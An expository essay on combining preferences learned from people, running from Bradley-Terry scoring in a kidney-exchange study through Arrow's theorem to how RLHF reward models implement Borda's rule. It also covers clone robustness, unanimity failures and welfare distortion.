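# Aggregating continuous, high-dimensional preferences learned from people

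## From ranking eight patient profiles to combining functions over a continuum

Preference aggregation turns several people's preferences into one collective ranking, choice or policy. Economists and political theorists have worked on it since the eighteenth century, mostly with elections in mind, where each voter ranks a short list of candidates. With machine learning, a program can use one person's choices, ratings or behaviour to fit a function that assigns a number to every action in some space, including actions the person never considered. Combining several such functions is a newer problem, and it is not obvious how much of the older theory applies.

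### Eight profiles, 28 questions

Kidney exchange is a worked example of the short-list case. It serves patients who each have a willing but medically incompatible donor. Two such patients can trade, each receiving a kidney from the other's donor. Often several sets of trades would help the same number of patients. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) proposed using ordinary people's moral judgements to break these ties.

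The researchers began by asking 100 people, recruited online, which facts about a patient should count. Age came up most often, followed by habits such as diet and drinking, and then by health problems unrelated to the kidneys. The researchers gave each of these two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. That makes eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 participants saw all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each should receive a single kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

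The researchers pooled these choices, meaning that they treated them as one sample regardless of who had made which, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to them. The model gives each profile *i* a positive score pᵢ and sets the chance that a participant picks *i* over *j* at

P(*i* over *j*) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

If we write each score as pᵢ = exp(sᵢ), the same chance becomes a logistic function of sᵢ − sⱼ. Only the ratios of the p's matter, since doubling every p leaves the predictions unchanged. Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fit with three imaginary patients. Of 100 people asked about each pair, 63 pick *a* over *b*, 72 pick *a* over *c*, and 58 pick *b* over *c*. The best-fitting scores for *a*, *b* and *c* are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The predictions are not exact because two free ratios must fit three observed frequencies.

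The scores for the real data are below. The last column holds a second set of weights, which the researchers used as a check.

| Patient profile | Bradley-Terry score | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinking, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rare drinking, past cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, frequent drinking, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rare drinking, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
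| 30, frequent drinking, past cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rare drinking, past cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, frequent drinking, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, frequent drinking, past cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The matching program ran twice. The first run found the largest number of patients that any set of trades could serve. The second run chose the set of trades with the highest total score among those that served that many patients. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary program and the adapted one each matched about 62% of the pairs, but the adapted program matched patients of the top profile nearly twice as often as patients of the bottom one. Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

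The top score is more than four times the second. That gap reflects how rarely participants passed over the top patient, and Freedman and colleagues note that it does not mean saving such a patient is four times as important. To test whether the size of the gaps mattered, they replaced the fitted scores with the evenly spaced weights, which keep only the order of the profiles. The two sets of weights produced nearly the same matches, so for breaking ties among eight kinds of patient, the order mattered and the exact scores made little difference.

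### What a continuum changes

In 2020 a commentator on AI alignment wrote that a statistical method this simple could not combine quantitative preferences over continuous action spaces, such as those a complex reward model would learn from a person.

A *preference function*, which economists call a utility function, gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. A *reward model* is a preference function that a machine-learning program has fitted to the choices, ratings or behaviour of a person or group. An option may be a single action, such as a dose or a temperature, or it may be a policy. In the standard model of sequential decisions, the world is in some *state* at each moment, the agent takes an *action*, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state,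 or the probability of taking each action. Even a very small policy, such as one that sets a building's temperature for each hour of the day, is a point in a space of 24 dimensions.

The claim is too strong as a statement about what a computer can calculate. Freedman and colleagues fitted a second version of their model, in which a profile's score is a linear function of its attributes plus a random error term. The formula doesn't require each attribute to have only two values. Given age in years and drinks per month, the same fitted model can score every combination of the two. The method therefore runs on a continuum, but the value of its output there is questionable.

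With eight profiles, every participant could compare every pair. Ten attributes with ten levels each would give ten billion profiles and about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a continuum has infinitely many. People will have compared almost none of these pairs, so the estimated value of a typical option depends on assumptions about the function's shape. Two functions can match every recorded choice and still assign different values to the option that wins. Searching for the best option makes this problem worse, because the search does not distinguish between options that people would like and options whose value the fitted function overestimates.

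Strength of preference also starts to matter. Suppose Ana and Ben share a thermostat. Ana's preference function for a temperature *x* is −(*x* − 18)², and Ben's is −*k*(*x* − 22)², where *k* is positive. Changing *k* doesn't affect how Ben ranks any two temperatures, but it does affect which temperature has the highest sum of the two functions. That temperature is (18 + 22*k*)/(1 + *k*), which is 20 degrees when *k* is 1 and 21 degrees when *k* is 3. In the kidney simulations, changing the weights while preserving the order of the profiles barely changed the matches. Raising *k* from 1 to 3 also preserves each person's order, but it moves the outcome by a full degree, and other positive values of *k* can produce any temperature strictly between 18 and 22.

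### Ordinal information and Arrow's theorem

The thermostat example shows the difference between *ordinal* information, which covers only which of two options a person prefers, and *cardinal* information, which also includes by how much. Adding Ana's function to Ben's also requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Choosing *k* implicitly makes that judgement.

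Ordinal information is enough for some purposes, such as checking whether an option is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other option is better for someone and worse for nobody. Setting the thermostat to 25 degrees is not Pareto efficient, since both Ana and Ben would rather have 22. Every temperature from 18 to 22 is efficient, so the test rules out settings outside that range but doesn't help Ana and Ben choose within it.

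Majority voting can sometimes go further on ordinal information alone. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. It has an obvious claim to be the collective choice, but one doesn't always exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the classic example, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. One person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is coherent, so there is no Condorcet winner.

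Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem does not lie with majority voting in particular. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and ask five things of it:

- It works for whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
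- There is no single person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.

No rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles, which one of the conditions forbids. The pooled Bradley-Terry fit violates the last condition, since a profile's score depends on how it compares with all the other profiles, not just one.

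Moving to a continuum does not by itself avoid the theorem, even if every preference function must be continuous. Some versions of the theorem need much less than complete freedom of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a typical proof requires only that people could rank some three options in any way. Continuous functions allow this because they can take any values at three separate points.

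The more promising way around Arrow's theorem is to use cardinal information. Arrow deliberately allowed only ordinal information, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to cardinal information and to various assumptions about how people's utilities compare. Learned preference functions seem well suited to this approach because they already give numerical values. But adding those values across people may not be meaningful, and the *k* in Ben's function is a reason for doubt. The commentator who doubted the Bradley-Terry method also cited the impossibility theorems as an objection to any rule under which people vote only once, and proposed that learned stand-ins for people vote repeatedly instead.

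### Witnesses to one truth, or parties to a disagreement

There is a question that comes before the choice of rule. When two people give different answers, is at least one of them mistaken?

In an *estimation* task the answer is yes. There is a correct preference function, each person reports it with some error, and the goal is to recover it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) formalizes this task. A learner watches several people, the teachers, act in the same environment and tries to find a good policy for itself. The reward for taking an action in a state is a weighted sum of the features of that action and state. The weights of teacher *i* are wᵢ = w₀ + ηᵢ, where w₀ is the true weights, shared by everyone, and ηᵢ is random noise. Each teacher acts optimally according to their own slightly wrong weights.

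Noothigattu and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the teachers are like-minded. If the teachers' rewards diverged wildly, a single policy learned from all of them might not behave coherently. And without w₀, there would be no standard for evaluating the learned policy. They justify the assumption morally with an analogy from John Rawls. Competent speakers share a grammar but make mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Similarly, people might share moral rules but apply them badly.

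The learner sees only the teachers' behaviour, not their weights. If it could see the weights, and the errors had no common bias, averaging would make the noise vanish as the number of teachers grew. From behaviour alone, certain standard algorithms produce a policy that does about as well, judged by w₀, as picking a teacher at random and copying that teacher throughout. This is close to the best possible when the noise is moderate. But the policy can fall short of the best one even with infinitely many teachers, and in the worst case no algorithm can close the gap. The proof constructs a choice among three actions and two candidates for w₀. Under either candidate, exactly a third of the teachers choose each action, but the best action differs, so no amount of observation can reveal which candidate is true.

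In another of their examples, estimation can give a very different answer from a vote. Three actions have the features (1, 1), (2, −δ) and (−δ, 2), where δ is a small positive number, and the true weights are (1, 1). The balanced action is therefore worth 2, and each lopsided one is worth 2 − δ. Noise makes most teachers favour one feature over the other, so most choose a lopsided action. With 500 simulated teachers and a moderate level of noise, the most popular action was typically the wrong one when δ was below about 1. An algorithm that modelled the noise still identified the balanced action nearly every time, except when δ was very close to zero.

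In an *aggregation* task there is no w₀. Some people care more about the first feature and others about the second. An aggregation rule might also select the balanced action, as a compromise, but this would need a different justification, which could not be that the people who chose otherwise had misjudged their own goals. If most people cared more about the first feature, there would be no reason to expect the two methods to agree.

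Freedman and colleagues place their kidney study in the literature that treats voting as a way of estimating an underlying truth, but they also acknowledge that moral judgements conflict between people. The pooled scores can't distinguish uncertainty within each participant from disagreement between participants. For example, the 30-year-old light drinker with a past cancer scores 0.236 and the healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker scores 0.103, which puts the chance of choosing the light drinker at about 70%. That figure would result if every participant wavered and chose the light drinker seven times in ten, or if 70% of participants firmly favoured the light drinker and 30% firmly favoured the heavy drinker. The fit treats the minority answers as noise in both cases, even though in the second they are the considered opinion of almost a third of participants.

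Telling these cases apart requires knowing which answers came from the same person. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses this information from the same survey. It models each participant as having their own weights for age, drinking and cancer, which follow a bell-shaped distribution across the population. One set of weights has to account for all 28 of a person's answers, so a consistent minority looks different from general wavering. The matching program then drew a new set of weights for each pair that joined the exchange, instead of using one fixed list of scores.

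Freedman judged the results by the rank of the recipient's profile under the drawn weights, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median was 3.24 for the new method, 3.66 for the single list of scores and 4.06 for a program that ignored profiles. This comparison favours the new method more than it appears to, since the new method tries to satisfy the same drawn weights that define the ranks. Not every minority answer reflects principled disagreement, either. Some participants chose the heavy drinker over an otherwise identical light drinker, and a few of them may have clicked the wrong button. Still, the argument against a single list does not depend on the size of the improvement. If people do disagree about whose claim is stronger, one list of scores may not match any real person's views.

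### Three kinds of failure

To say that a method "does not work" for continuous preferences can mean quite different things.

A rule that has to inspect every pair of options can't be carried out on a continuum, because it would never finish. A calculation that is only difficult is less of an obstacle. Finding the best set of trades in a kidney exchange is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every case, but exchanges still solve the problem regularly.

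It can also mean that the calculation goes through but its guarantee no longer holds. The algorithms that Noothigattu and colleagues recommend would still produce a policy if run on teachers who want opposite things. But their bound on how far such a policy falls short of the best one assumes that the teachers share a w₀, and without it there is no best policy to compare against. This failure is easy to miss because the output looks the same as it would if the bound held.

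Or the preferences may lack the information the method needs. The 289 participants never had to choose between saving two patients of one profile and three of another, so their answers do not determine how many patients of one profile should count for how many of another. This is why Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Asking ten thousand more participants the same 28 questions would not have helped, because the missing information required a different question.

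## Fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons

The kidney study pooled choices among eight profiles. Developers of language models pool choices over an option space with no practical limit. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A neural network serves as the reward model: it takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the sum, over all recorded choices, of

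log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))),

where r is the reward, y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the network's output as the score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

The network can score any text, so pooling preferences remains computable over a huge option space. It is less clear what the pooling computes when annotators disagree, because the loss has no term for who made which choice.

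### The fit ranks options by Borda score

There is an exact answer for an idealised case, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out with a short proof. Suppose that comparisons are unlimited and that each option can have any score, regardless of the scores of the others. Let D be the probability distribution from which the compared options come, and let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The fit then minimises

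L(r) = −E[P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where E is the average over independent draws of y and z from D, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function.

The *Borda score* of an option y is the average of P(y over z) when z is drawn from D. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the eighteenth century proposed giving a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The theorem is that the best-fitting r ranks options exactly by their Borda scores.

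To see why, change r(y) slightly and hold every other score fixed. The loss changes at the rate

D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)],

where the average is now over z alone. At the minimum this rate is zero for every option that D can produce, so

Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is how often y wins, and the right side is how often the model predicts it will. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every option, because z always comes from the same distribution. So one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

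The three imaginary patients from the kidney study illustrate the identity. The fitted scores predicted 64 and 71 wins for patient *a* against the other two, when the true figures were 63 and 72. Both predictions are off by one, but both pairs add up to 135. The totals for *b* and *c* match as well, so the fit reproduces each option's total wins but not the results of individual comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF. It treats the annotator's identity as one example of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, because an option that always wins would otherwise have no finite best-fitting score.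 The penalty guarantees a unique solution and doesn't change the ranking by Borda score.

So pooling implements Borda's voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it. The rule rewards broad acceptability, so an option that does fairly well against every alternative can outrank one that a majority prefers to it. Halpern and colleagues note that this suits people who want a compromise, while critics complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. The rule also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, and it gives annotators reasons to misreport their preferences.

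### The choice of comparisons affects the ranking

The distribution D can decide the outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben each pick whichever of two temperatures is closer to their own ideal, which is 18 degrees for Ana and 22 for Ben. If the compared temperatures are drawn uniformly from 16 to 30 degrees, 22 has the highest Borda score, at 0.79, and 18 scores 0.71. If they are drawn uniformly from 10 to 24 degrees, the two scores swap and 18 wins.

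Each person's preferences are the same in both cases, but the first range contains more temperatures that are too hot for both of them. Ana and Ben both prefer 22 to anything hotter, whereas Ben prefers 18 to a hot temperature only if it is above 26. The pooled fit therefore violates Arrow's last condition, because its order of 18 and 22 depends on which other options are present.

The choice of comparisons does not matter if some set of scores reproduces every choice frequency exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit then recovers those frequencies on whatever pairs the data contain. Such scores could exist if everyone shared the same scores and made random errors of the Bradley-Terry kind. If no set of scores fits exactly, the result is the closest approximation by Kullback-Leibler divergence,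 a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each pair's error then counts in proportion to how often the pair appears. The choice of comparisons therefore matters most when people really disagree, since a mixture of people with different scores does not in general follow a single Bradley-Terry model.

In RLHF the compared responses usually come from a language model, so the responses it tends to produce affect which ones look good. Further training can magnify this effect. In an idealised version, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β·r), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. When β is large, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in how often people see a response.

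### Near-duplicates

Suppose three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A has 3 Borda points and B has 2, so A wins. If we add B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it, three people rank the options A, B, B′ and two rank them B, B′, A. A now has 6 points, B has 7 and B′ has 2, so B wins.

The same three people still prefer A to B, but B gains five points from comparisons with its near-copy, B′, while A gains only three. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives A, B and B′ rewards of 0, 0.31 and −1.24. It predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% choose A.

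Everyone in this example can tell B from B′, but duplicates can also change the result when nobody can tell them apart. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 70% prefer B to C. The win rates add up to 1.15 for A and 1.10 for B, so A is ahead. Adding an indistinguishable copy of C raises the totals to 1.70 for A and 1.80 for B. This puts B ahead because B does better than A against C, and that advantage now counts twice.

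In a continuum, every option has infinitely many neighbours that people value almost equally, as long as their preference functions are continuous. An election organiser can remove a duplicate from the ballot, but these near-duplicates can't all be removed, and how many appear in the data depends on how the options were sampled. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models have the same problem, because their responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each phrased in many ways. Such paraphrases are harder to merge than exact copies.

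Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into a formal requirement. A fitting method is *robust to approximate clones* if adding a new option close enough to an existing one has only a small effect. The two must receive nearly equal rewards, and no other option's reward may move by more than a small amount. More precisely, for any tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that a new option within ε of an old one causes no discrepancy larger than δ. The standard fit fails this test. Their alternative, the weighted fit, works as follows:

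1. Represent every option as a point in a bounded space S with a measure of distance. For texts, the points can be *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists.
2. Give each compared option a weight equal to the share of S that is closer to it than to any other compared option.
3. Multiply each pair's term in the Bradley-Terry loss by the weights of both options, and multiply each option's penalty term by its own weight.
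4. Minimise the resulting loss.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights on a unit square. Options at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When an option is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395, and the weight at (1, 1) falls to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than (1, 1) had alone. The weights at (0, 0) and (1, 0) fall to 0.34 and 0.24. As the new option moves closer to (1, 1), the combined weight approaches 0.375 and the other two weights return to their original values.

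The weighted fit ranks options by a weighted win rate, in which beating an option with few similar alternatives counts for more than beating one with many. In the example with C, the two copies share C's original weight, so A stays ahead of B.

The guarantee assumes that the share of people who prefer one option to another changes smoothly as the options move, so people split almost evenly between very close options. The five people who rank B′ just below B break this assumption, because all of them prefer B however close B′ is. If A has a weight of one half and B and B′ have a quarter each, the weighted win rates are 0.55 for A and 0.575 for B, counting each option as tied with itself, so B still wins. The weights remove the effect of duplicates when people respond noisily to small differences, but may not when people always notice and act on them.

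Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. The researchers trained neural reward models on the original comparisons and on a version with near-duplicates added. With the standard fit, adding the near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted fit, the averages for all three topics hardly changed. The researchers say this single constructed case does not indicate how common the problem is in practice.

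Even where its guarantee holds, the weighted fit still depends on a distribution. It uses the answers for the nearest compared options to approximate the fit that would result if people had compared every point in S. In effect, this replaces an accidental distribution with an even spread over S, and somebody has to choose S. In the thermostat example, a range of 16 to 30 degrees favours Ben, while a range of 10 to 24 favours Ana.

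The choice of distance measure also matters. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have nearly identical embeddings, although a patient would care a great deal about the difference. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, with this method, the designer no longer has to find duplicates but must instead specify when two responses count as close.

### How generalisation breaks unanimity

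When each option has its own freely adjustable score, the fit at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to some third option also prefers y to it, so y has the higher Borda score. But such a model can't score options outside the data. To generalise, a reward model needs a limited set of parameters shared by all options, so changing one option's score changes the scores of others.

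Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons can violate unanimity. In their model, each option is a list of features, and both the people's preference functions and the fitted reward are weighted sums of those features. For any convex loss that meets mild conditions, including the Bradley-Terry loss, there are cases in which everyone prefers y to z but the fitted reward ranks z above y. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) that the published proof contains a wrong value, but that the error is correctable and the result stands.

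*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives the counterexample using only two features. One group puts weights (1, 1) on the features, and the other puts weights (−1, 0). The three options are *a* = (2, 1), *b* = (1, 1) and *c* = (0, 0). The first group values them at 3, 2 and 0, and the second at −2, −1 and 0, so the groups rank them in opposite orders. If the first group is twice as large as the second, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward has weights of about (0.47, 0).

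Now suppose we add a near-copy of each option, with the copy of *c* at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups value this copy at 0.01 and *c* at 0, so everyone prefers the copy. But the near-copies barely change the fitted weights, so the reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature. That feature is negative for the copy of *c*, so its reward is slightly below zero and it ranks below *c*.

The reason is partly geometric. The fitted weights can have only one direction in the plane and one length. Longer weights make predictions more confident, and on disputed comparisons a confident prediction adds a large loss whenever someone chose the other way. Disagreement therefore limits the length, a limit that Hollender and Kraiczy compare to a budget. Comparisons between distant options, or in directions that many comparisons share, have the most influence over how the fit uses this limited length.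 The comparison between *c* and its copy contributes almost the same loss whichever the fit ranks first, because the two are so close together.

The fitted model can reverse a comparison even without disagreement, if something else limits the length of its weights. Suppose one person has weights (0.5, 1) and compares the options (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The person ranks the last option above (0, 0). If the fitted weights must have length 1, the best fit is close to (1, 0), because it gives the most confident predictions for the comparisons between distant options. Those weights rank (−0.01, 0.01) below (0, 0).

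A mix of people's weights respects unanimity everywhere if nobody's weights count negatively and the mix does not cancel out to zero. The fitted weights (0.47, 0) are not such a mix of (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Pooled comparisons do not keep people's weights separate, so the fit is not restricted to these mixes.

Halpern and colleagues argue that violating unanimity matters, even though large groups are hardly ever unanimous, because unanimity is the strongest consensus the data could contain and every standard voting rule respects it. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that unanimity would be common if the voters were principles instead of people. Some developers judge responses by a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each principle can be treated as a voter. A reward model that violates unanimity would then give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful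 and more harmful.

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree. In their construction, two people care only about an option's first coordinate and one cares only about its second. All three agree about only one pair of options, preferring a point just above and to the right of the origin to the origin itself. The other options are placed so that, if these two points coincided, the unique best-fitting polynomial of the allowed degree would be −*x* − *y*. Separating the two points by a tiny distance changes the best-fitting polynomial only slightly. It still falls as either coordinate rises, so it ranks the unanimously preferred point below the origin.

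For degree *d*, the construction uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 options, or 8 when *d* is 2. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two up, for a suitable bound on the size of the parameters.

These results are about worst cases. For each class of reward functions, there is a data set that leads to a violation of unanimity, but a sufficiently flexible model could fit that data set without one. Fitting the data would not establish how the model behaves on options outside it.

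Changing the data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity, even for pairs that nobody compared, if the comparisons are all equally long and point evenly in all directions. Real data won't look like this unless it is deliberately designed to, and even then the fit can contradict the majority.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

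Before fitting, developers often ask several annotators about the same pair, keep only the majority's answer and treat the rest as noise. If they do this for every pair, each P(y over z) becomes 1 or 0, and an option's Borda score is the share of head-to-head majority votes it wins. Ranking options by this share is *Copeland's rule*, and by the Borda theorem, a fit with free scores to this data produces that ranking.

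Majority labels change the result in the example with B′. A wins because it beats both B and B′ by three votes to two. More generally, a Condorcet winner always comes first if one exists, since no other option wins all its contests. But a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

Duplicates can still matter when majorities form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each has one win. If we then add a copy of C that everyone ranks just below C, B and C have two wins each, while A still has one.

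Majority labels don't solve the unanimity problem either when scores are linear. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Ge's group also showed that no rule can guarantee unanimity in that setting if its only input is which option wins each majority vote. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that also uses the list of unanimous pairs. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it tries the remaining options in order of their Copeland scores and accepts the first one that leaves some linear reward able to fit both the ranking so far and every unanimous pair. The resulting ranking respects unanimity, and it matches the majority's ranking whenever the majority votes produce a consistent one. In the counterexample above, the rule returns the first group's ranking, with the copy of *c* above *c*.

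The rule needs a finite list of options, and its guarantees cover only that list. With *m* options, it may have to solve on the order of *m*² optimisation problems. It also needs at least one linear reward that orders every unanimous pair as people do. Without one, it can't fill even the first position. Ge and colleagues ensure that such a reward exists by assuming that each person's ranking is itself linear in the features.

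Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They give each option an adjustable bonus on top of its linear reward and require the total to order every unanimous pair correctly, along with as many majority pairs as cycles allow. Their method keeps the bonuses small and penalizes the linear part for each pair it orders incorrectly. After fitting, they discard the bonuses and use only the linear part, because options outside the data have no bonus.

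The researchers compared this method with the ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. In each discussion, five people ranked four statements. They sampled 500 discussions at a time and represented each of the 2,000 statements by a fixed embedding with 768 dimensions. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed the majority's preference on 2.24% of the pairs where all five people agreed and 22.71% of the pairs with a smaller majority, compared with 0.44% and 1.72% for the new method.

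The embedding was therefore not the main cause of the Bradley-Terry fit's errors, since another linear reward on the same features avoided most of them. But the researchers counted errors on the same rankings they had used for fitting, and 768 adjustable weights can easily fit 2,000 statements closely, so the figures do not show which method would do better on new statements. Both rewards were also linear functions of a fixed embedding, while developers often train the embedding together with the reward, so the error rates may not apply to the reward models in deployed systems.

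## What comparisons leave out about strength of preference

Suppose that 60% of people value option A at 0.6 and option B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the option they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But the mean value is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. B has the higher mean because each person in the minority prefers it by 1, while each person in the majority prefers A by only 0.1.

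The mean value of an option across people is its *welfare*. Ranking options by welfare assumes that a point on the scale is worth the same to everybody, and the thermostat example showed that we can't tell from people's choices whether that is true. Even if it is, a reward model fitted to these comparisons would put A first, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change the order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a more realistic case. A company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions, using its customers' choices between responses. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority avoid a small annoyance, but the other customers lose information they may need to afford college.

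They also give a formula that shows how strength of preference is lost. An option's Borda score, which determines its rank in a pooled fit, is the average of its percentiles in different people's values. If a person's values follow a bell curve, an extremely valuable option may be only a few percentiles above a merely good one. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving extreme preferences their full weight isn't always desirable, since catering to the people who hold them could be dangerous.

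### Noisy answers carry some information about strength

People make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so their mistakes contain information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A person who values A at u(A) and B at u(B) picks A with probability

σ(η · (u(A) − u(B))),

where σ is the logistic function and η is the precision of people's choices. When η is about 4.6, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99% of cases.

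With that precision, the majority in the opening example picks A only 61% of the time, because its gap is just 0.1. The minority picks B 99% of the time. Overall, A wins 37% of the comparisons, so B comes first, as it does by welfare. If η is above about 16, the majority chooses consistently enough for A to win again.

If the chance of picking A rose in a straight line with the gap in value, the overall win rate would give the mean gap exactly. But the logistic curve is nearly straight only for small gaps and flattens for large ones. A gap of 1 therefore shifts the win rate less than ten times as far as a gap of 0.1 does, so strong preferences get less than their full weight.

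### Different welfare, identical data

Because of this flattening, populations with different welfare can produce the same comparisons. Suppose η is still 4.6, 18.7% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 81.3% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The small group picks A 99% of the time and the large group picks it 39% of the time, so the comparisons split evenly, even though A's welfare is 0.187 and B's is 0.081. If we swap A and B throughout, B has 2.3 times the welfare of A, but the comparisons still split evenly, so we can't distinguish the two populations however many anonymous comparisons we collect.

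According to Halpern and colleagues, such pairs of populations exist whenever the link between value and choice is nonlinear, even with only two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar result for people who always choose what they value more. No matter how many anonymous comparisons an algorithm receives, there is some population for which it fails to rank options by mean value.

They also found that a pooled fit does rank options by mean value if each person's departures from the mean are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, with a mild restriction on its shape. These assumptions are plausible for random errors of judgement, but not for the students in the grant example, who disagree much more about one kind of response than about others.

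Training without a reward model has the same problem. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts a language model directly on the comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that DPO can't in general produce the policy with the highest average value, because one could work backwards from that policy to the average values, which anonymous comparisons don't reveal.

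Noise is also an imperfect measure of strength for a single person. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that when noise varies between prompts, only the gap in value divided by the noise can be inferred from choices, so doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged. The same algebra applies if noise varies between people. Someone who answers very consistently may care a great deal or may just be careful. Gölz and colleagues rule out this ambiguity by giving everyone the same η.

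### How much welfare a method can lose

A method that cannot identify the best option may still find a good one. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest attainable welfare to the welfare the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest attainable welfare.

Gölz and colleagues calculate distortion for values between 0 and 1 and an unlimited number of comparisons. The two options in each comparison come independently from a fixed distribution that gives every option a positive probability. Their bounds use the quantity

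D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. It equals the slope of the choice curve at its steepest point divided by its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, so it measures how far the curve is from a straight line.

The table gives their results for training without a penalty for departing from the base model, the language model that training starts from. The last column applies their formulas to the case where people pick the best option over the worst one 99% of the time.

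| Method | Distortion | When η is about 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D(η), for a large number of options | At least 2.34 |
| Maximal lottery | Exactly D(η) | 2.34 |
| RLHF, which picks the option with the highest Borda score | More than D(η), approaching at least η for large η; at most D(η)² | Between about 3.1 and 5.5 |

The first row comes from extending the example of identical data to many options. A minority values one special option at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority values it at 0 and all others at some small amount. With suitable group sizes, every comparison splits evenly, so the comparisons don't identify the special option. With enough options, a method nearly always picks one of the others, and the loss approaches a factor of D(η) as the small amount shrinks.

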